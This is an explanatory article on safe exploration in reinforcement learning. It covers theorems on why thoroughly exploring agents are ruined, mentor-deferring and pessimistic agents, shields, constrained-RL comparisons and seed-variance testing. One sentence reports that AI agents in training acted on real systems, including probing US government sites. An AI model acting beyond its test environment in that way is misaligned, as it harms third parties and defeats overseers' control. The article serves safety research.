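A quantilizer relies on ordinary choices being safe, but an exploring agent deliberately makes unusual ones, some of which may be irreversible. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, one of which destroys it. At each step, it has a 1% chance of picking among the ten uniformly at random. Exploration therefore gives it a 0.1% chance of destroying itself at each step, so it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps even if all its other choices are perfect.

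Exploring less often helps the agent survive longer but doesn't guarantee its survival. If the agent picks at random 0.1% of the time, it has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it has a 47% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 24% chance of surviving a million, and the probability keeps falling towards zero. With probability 1/t², it has an 84% chance of surviving forever, but it makes only about 1.6 random choices on average, too few to learn what ten actions do.

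### Why thorough exploration ends in ruin

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including environments that never restart and that depend on everything the agent has done so far.

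In their set-up, each reward lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected average future reward, with later rewards usually counting for less, so it also lies between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the gap

(best value achievable from the agent's present position) − (value of the agent's own policy)

approaches zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time approaches zero. Both standards ignore past mistakes. An agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing meets them perfectly, because no policy could do better from there.

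The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that the agent no longer keeps getting recognisable opportunities to bring the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for being unable to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

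The proof starts from an agent that has pressed a certain button three times and will never press it again. A second world could be identical to the real one, except that the fourth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds. In the second world, it never obtains the available value of 1, so the gap between its value and the best possible value never closes. An agent that is optimal in every world must therefore press the button a fourth time, and by the same reasoning a fifth and a sixth. It tries every plan again and again in every situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

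The danger comes from exploring thoroughly, whether or not the exploration is random. BayesExp, one of the agents the theorem covers, explores without a random draw whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly shrinking threshold, and it comes to the same harm. The theorem doesn't apply to epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 1/t, which isn't thorough enough because it can miss features of the environment that appear at ever longer intervals. This kind of exploration can still be fatal, as the ten-action example shows.

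The theorem doesn't specify how long ruin takes, and it covers only agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. A designer who builds in the knowledge that the button never brings paradise removes the agent's reason for pressing it. Incapacitation can also be harmless. For example, a fence that permanently keeps a robot away from a cliff counts as incapacitation because it makes falling inaccessible, but it doesn't hurt the robot. An agent in a dangerous world therefore needs some protection that it doesn't have to discover by trial and error.

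An agent can also give up the guarantee and explore only when it expects to benefit, as Demski recommended. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. The expected loss from another try is then greater than the expected gain, so the agent stops exploring, even though it might be missing a higher reward.

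### Asking a mentor and assuming the worst

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. A random draw decides whether the mentor takes the next action, and the probability is higher when the agent expects to learn more from watching. This probability approaches zero because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

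In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that, once entered, deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Much of Mentee's success depended on the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the test provides little evidence about tasks where nobody knows what is dangerous.

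Mentee explores safely, but when it acts for itself it maximises expected reward, so a mistaken belief could still lead it into a trap. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this by making the agent assume the worst. The agent adds world models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set. It defers to the mentor if that policy's worst-case value is zero, or if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better.

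The safety proof is almost a mirror image of the argument about the button. For any event that has never happened, imagine a world identical to the real one, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. The agent's experience can't refute this model, so if β is high enough, the model stays in the set. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks something else or asks. An imagined heaven pushes the optimal agent to try everything, while an imagined hell keeps the pessimistic agent from being the first to try something. The guarantee is

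P(agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the "hell" version divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 10%, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is negative. A 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise w and make the condition easier to meet.

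Designers don't have to describe the event for this to work, though checking whether it has happened must not take too much computation. But the agent also avoids causing good events that have never happened before, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models, so engineers could not build such an agent today. The result is best read as a proof that an agent can be cautious about unknown dangers and still perform well.

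### Moving the mistakes somewhere harmless

The most common engineering method is to explore in simulation. A simulated robot can fall hundreds of thousands of times without harm, but Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that one fall can damage a real robot. The exploration itself is harmless, but what the robot learns is only as reliable as the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot may fall on a turn that never caused a fall in simulation.

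For a software agent, the equivalent of a simulator is an isolated test environment, which protects other systems only while the agent's actions stay inside it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after agents acted on real systems. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) does not mention added noise as a cause of OpenAI's incidents.

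Designers can also reduce the noise before deployment, as AlphaGo Zero's designers did for matches. This makes random slips rarer but doesn't correct any mistaken estimates, and the learned behaviour may be safe only without noise. An agent like the Q-learner on the cliff edge will start falling again if designers restore the noise so that it can adapt to a change.

### Blocking actions and taking over control

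In the ten-action example, blocking the fatal action removes the risk and leaves the agent free to explore the other nine. A program that replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones is called a shield. It protects only against the actions its designers have listed as forbidden. Cohen and Hutter accept that designers could hard-code an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but consider this infeasible in complex environments. They also warn against relying on a human supervisor to step in. A person may never take some dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

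Another approach is to block states instead of actions. The designer marks out a safe region, and a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves it. Some of the recorded actions are then the controller's, and if the training program treats them as the agent's own, it pulls the agent towards the controller's behaviour. SafeExplorer leaves out the controller's steps when it updates the policy, but still counts the reward from the whole episode.

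This method led to 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls in training than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on three simulated robots with ten random seeds each. Its final rewards were at least as high. The comparison assumes that a working recovery controller already exists, and Daneshmand and colleagues expect it to stay on after training. The controller doesn't prevent every fall, and on a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of its interventions ended in one.

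### Constrained reinforcement learning

Instead of forbidding particular actions, designers can give harm its own score, called cost, and set a limit d:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

A common way to train such an agent is to maximise reward − λ × (cost − d), where d is the limit on average cost. The program raises the penalty λ while average cost is above d and lowers it while average cost is below.

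When an agent must keep its average cost within a limit, choosing at random can earn more than any fixed choice. Suppose the limit is 25, the first route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and the second has a reward of 6 and a cost of 10. The only fixed choice within the limit is the second route, which earns 6. An agent that takes each route half the time has an average cost of 25 and earns an average of 8. The averaging argument against randomness doesn't apply here because the mixture stays within the limit even though the first route alone exceeds it.

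A limit on the average still lets the agent in this example exceed that limit on half its trips. It can also allow rare catastrophes. A policy with a cost of 5 in ordinary episodes and 10,000 in one episode out of 1,000 averages about 15, well within a limit of 25. If engineers test it on 128 episodes, they have an 88% chance of never seeing the catastrophe.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of handling cost with plain PPO, which ignores it. The comparison used eight simulated tasks, such as reaching goals while avoiding hazards, at three levels of difficulty, normally with ten seeds each. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policy's average cost was below the limit of 25.

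| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe (out of 24) | Highest reward among safe methods (out of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 6 | 1 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the penalty, with faster corrections | 19 | 1 |
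| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 20 | 6 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the penalty | 23 | 2 |

PPOLag was safe on almost every task but seldom earned the most reward, while P3O earned the most on a third of the tasks but exceeded the safety limit on seven. Safer behaviour doesn't always reduce performance much, though. In one episode of a navigation task, PPO reached 33 goals by going straight through hazards, and CRPO reached 31 while going round most of them.

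The ranking also depends on tuning. On a block-pushing task, a tighter limit on the size of PPO's updates raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. The table also describes only finished policies, so a method can score well even if it caused a great deal of harm during training, which is the main concern when exploring on a real robot.

### Staying near states known to be safe

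Some methods aim to limit harm during learning. The agent starts from a few states known to be safe and moves outwards only where it can predict the result with confidence. For example, suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees, and the slope of the ground changes by at most 1 degree per metre. If the rover measures a slope of 15 degrees, everywhere within 10 metres is safe. New measurements then extend the safe area. A hidden drop would break the assumption about slopes. The rover may also never reach a safe plateau beyond a dangerous strip.

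*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a method of this kind on data from the surface of Mars. The method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for an earlier method, and its final policy had an average reward of 0.981 instead of 0.567. It had no safety violations during exploration and the earlier method had one, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that the new method is safer.

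Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a whole policy known to be safe, though it may be slow or overcautious. Before each action, their agent, SOOPER, checks whether

cost so far + predicted cost of this action followed by the safe policy + allowance for uncertainty < d

Before exploring, the agent adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost and an allowance, with later costs counting for less. If the total is over the limit, it switches to the safe policy. For example, if the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the predicted cost is 12, an allowance of 2 brings the total to 24 and the agent may explore. An allowance of 5 brings it to 27, and the safe policy takes over. The allowance shrinks as the agent learns, so the agent can explore more widely over time. It tries out riskier behaviour only inside its learned model of the world.

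Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent keeps its expected cost within the limit in every episode of learning. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five seeds, it stayed within the limit throughout and ended up with about twice the reward of the policy it started from. The proof requires that the starting policy is safe, that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate, and that small changes in state or action have limited effects. It doesn't cover learning without restarts, so it doesn't apply to an agent that gets only one life, like the one with ten actions. It also doesn't cover constraints on particular states, such as never touching a certain tyre.

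A safety guarantee can also allow some failures. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that provides a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. A bound of 95%, for example, would allow up to one failure in 20. Safety violations still occurred during training, though there were far fewer in the later stages.

### Telling useful exploration from instability

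An agent that behaves erratically in training may be exploring usefully or may be unstable. The simplest test is to freeze its parameters, switch off the exploration noise and run it again. If the erratic behaviour stops, the noise was causing it directly; otherwise, the cause is in the environment or in what the agent has learned.

Engineers can check whether they have found all the sources of randomness by repeating the training with the same seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced identical parameters at every saved stage, and all scored 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. A single seed often sets both the network's starting parameters and its exploratory actions, so engineers who want to isolate the effect of exploration should give each its own seed and change only the exploration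 seed.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence", and credits Henderson and colleagues (2018) with drawing attention to the problem. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every task. The 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If 5% of runs end in disaster, the chance of seeing no disasters is 77% with five seeds and 36% with 20.

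Some of the measured difference between seeds comes from chance in the tests. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) tested the same trained networks repeatedly in simulated mazes and found that this chance accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without. Testing each network for longer reduces this part of the variance, and training more networks gives a better estimate of the rest. The variance between seeds also depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes it as small in its four environments, with a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate.

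Testing several noise levels gives more information than switching noise on and off. For the agent walking along the cliff, noise levels of 5%, 10% and 20% give chances of falling of about 12%, 22% and 40% per trip. The risk grows nearly in proportion to the noise because a single slip is enough to cause a fall. Suppose the delivery robot that corrects a tenth of its deviation at each step hits a wall at a deviation of 7. Its deviation exceeds 7 about 0.2% of the time at the original noise level and about 13% of the time at twice that level. A steep rise like this suggests that several slips have to add up before the agent fails, and that a modest cut in noise would help a lot.

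Engineers can test recovery directly by pushing the agent off course and measuring how much of the deviation remains. If a robot pushed 10 centimetres to one side is still 3.5 centimetres off after ten steps, it keeps about 90% of its deviation per step, so the value of *a* in the recovery model is about 0.9. If it is instead 26 centimetres off after ten steps, *a* is about 1.1 and small errors will grow. The pushes should vary in size, because a robot may recover from a push of 10 centimetres but fall over after one of 30.

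Engineers can check whether random actions improve later choices by comparing the rewards of agents trained with and without noise, the same comparison used to test for a changed objective. If exploration lost 50 points in training and the exploring agent then earns 0.2 points more per step, it makes up the loss after 250 steps. The benefit of continued exploration usually runs out. In a bandit problem that Cohen and colleagues analyse, the information expected from one more pull of an arm is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pulls so far, so the thousandth pull provides about a hundredth as much as the tenth. Once random actions stop changing the agent's estimates, they lower its reward and provide almost no information.

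This comparison has to include the agents that did not survive. In the ten-action example, about 63 of every 100 exploring agents do not survive to step 1,000. The other 37 may have learned a great deal, and an engineer who measured only their rewards would conclude that exploration had succeeded.
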